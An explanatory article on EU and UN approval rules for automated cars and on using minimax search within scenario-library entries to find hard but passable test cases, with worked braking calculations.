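The assessment of automated cars for approval in the European Union "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use of the vehicle, according to the recitals of Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. An amendment of March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adds a list of basic scenarios for cars that park themselves. In one, the tester places a small object at set points on the car's path, such as behind a curve or near the top of a ramp. In another, a moving object crosses in front of the car in a way that creates a high risk of collision.

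The crossing test is deliberately dangerous, but the regulation doesn't require the tester to make the object react to the car or to calculate the worst moment to cross. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios from the car's intended operating conditions. It could use this power to set tests that the manufacturer hasn't prepared for, although the provision doesn't require it to do so.

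The amendment also requires the parking car to avoid all collisions with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. Whether that is possible depends on when the test begins. If a pedestrian steps out 3 metres ahead, a car at the maximum permitted speed of 30 kilometres per hour cannot stop in time, because it needs 4.3 metres even if it brakes immediately at 8 metres per second squared. If it had slowed to 10 kilometres per hour beside the parked cars, it could stop in 2.2 metres, even with a 0.6-second delay before braking. The requirement therefore makes sense only if the test includes the approach, when the car can still slow down enough to stop in time.

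The United Nations rules put less weight on set tests. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that countries voted in June 2026 to adopt identical rules under two international agreements. The rules are not yet in force under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those members six months to object to the draft, Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

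According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests. The manufacturer must then show that its own scenarios cover enough. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by the software vendor Foretellix, quotes an annex under which coverage can refer both to the input scenarios and to the vehicle's behaviour in them.

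Neither that clause nor the test provisions of the European amendment call for an adversarial search. The stated aim of both systems is to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, according to a French transport ministry paper, DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024). Unforeseen situations are added mainly as new scenarios based on experience on the road. A manufacturer could still use the minimax game as evidence that it had looked for hard cases within a known situation, as long as it also showed that the cases were passable.

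### Searching inside a library entry

Testers can combine a scenario library with a minimax game. They take a realistic situation and its limits from the library, then solve the game to find the hardest case within those limits that is still possible to pass.

A cut-in entry in a scenario library might allow gaps from 6 to 40 metres and closing speeds of up to 10 metres per second. The tested car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and the other car keeps its speed after cutting in. Without a further limit, the game's solution would be a gap of 6 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, where no car could avoid a collision by braking. So the tester first specifies a response that a good car could manage, such as braking at 6 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that response needs a gap of at least 15.3 metres to keep the cars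 1 metre apart.

The game now searches only the passable combinations. With a five-second horizon, it chooses a gap of 15.3 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, which limits the car's progress to 114 metres, compared with 150 on an empty road. If the actual controller brakes just as hard but takes 0.9 seconds to react, the car would need 17.3 metres to match the other car's speed, which is more than the gap, so it would crash.

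Before storing the failure, the tester runs a reference controller in the same test to confirm that the test can be passed. The new entry should cover a range of gaps, not just one. At this closing speed, the slow controller fails to keep its distance at every gap between 15.3 and 18.3 metres, while the reference controller passes. If the other car had reacted to the tested car, the entry would also need to store the rule governing the other car's reactions.

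The new entry's exposure must come from traffic data, because the search targets dangerous cases and its results don't measure how often those cases occur. Even if none of the 414,770 recorded cut-ins fell in the new range, the formula for runs without a failure shows that its exposure could be as high as one cut-in in 138,000, provided the cut-ins are independent. The tester should also group similar failures before adding them to the library, since the crashes that Humeniuk and colleagues found fell into only a few patterns.

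Parts of this procedure have some evidence behind them. ScenicRules reports a search within one entry, in which an oncoming car turns across the tested car's path. The search found two quite different failures: in one run the tested car hit the other car, and in another it avoided the crash by swerving off the road. ScenicRules doesn't compare the search with random values in these results, so the search itself may have added little. Ruan and colleagues made a weak controller much safer by training it on generated test scenes, which supports keeping failures for training. Their result doesn't show that failures make good tests, and a failure used for training can no longer serve as an independent test of the same controller.

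None of these experiments tested whether adding failures to a library helps it catch more faults in the next system. An experimenter could test this by adding one controller's passable failures to one copy of a library and the same number of randomly chosen entries to another, then running both copies on controllers with planted faults.
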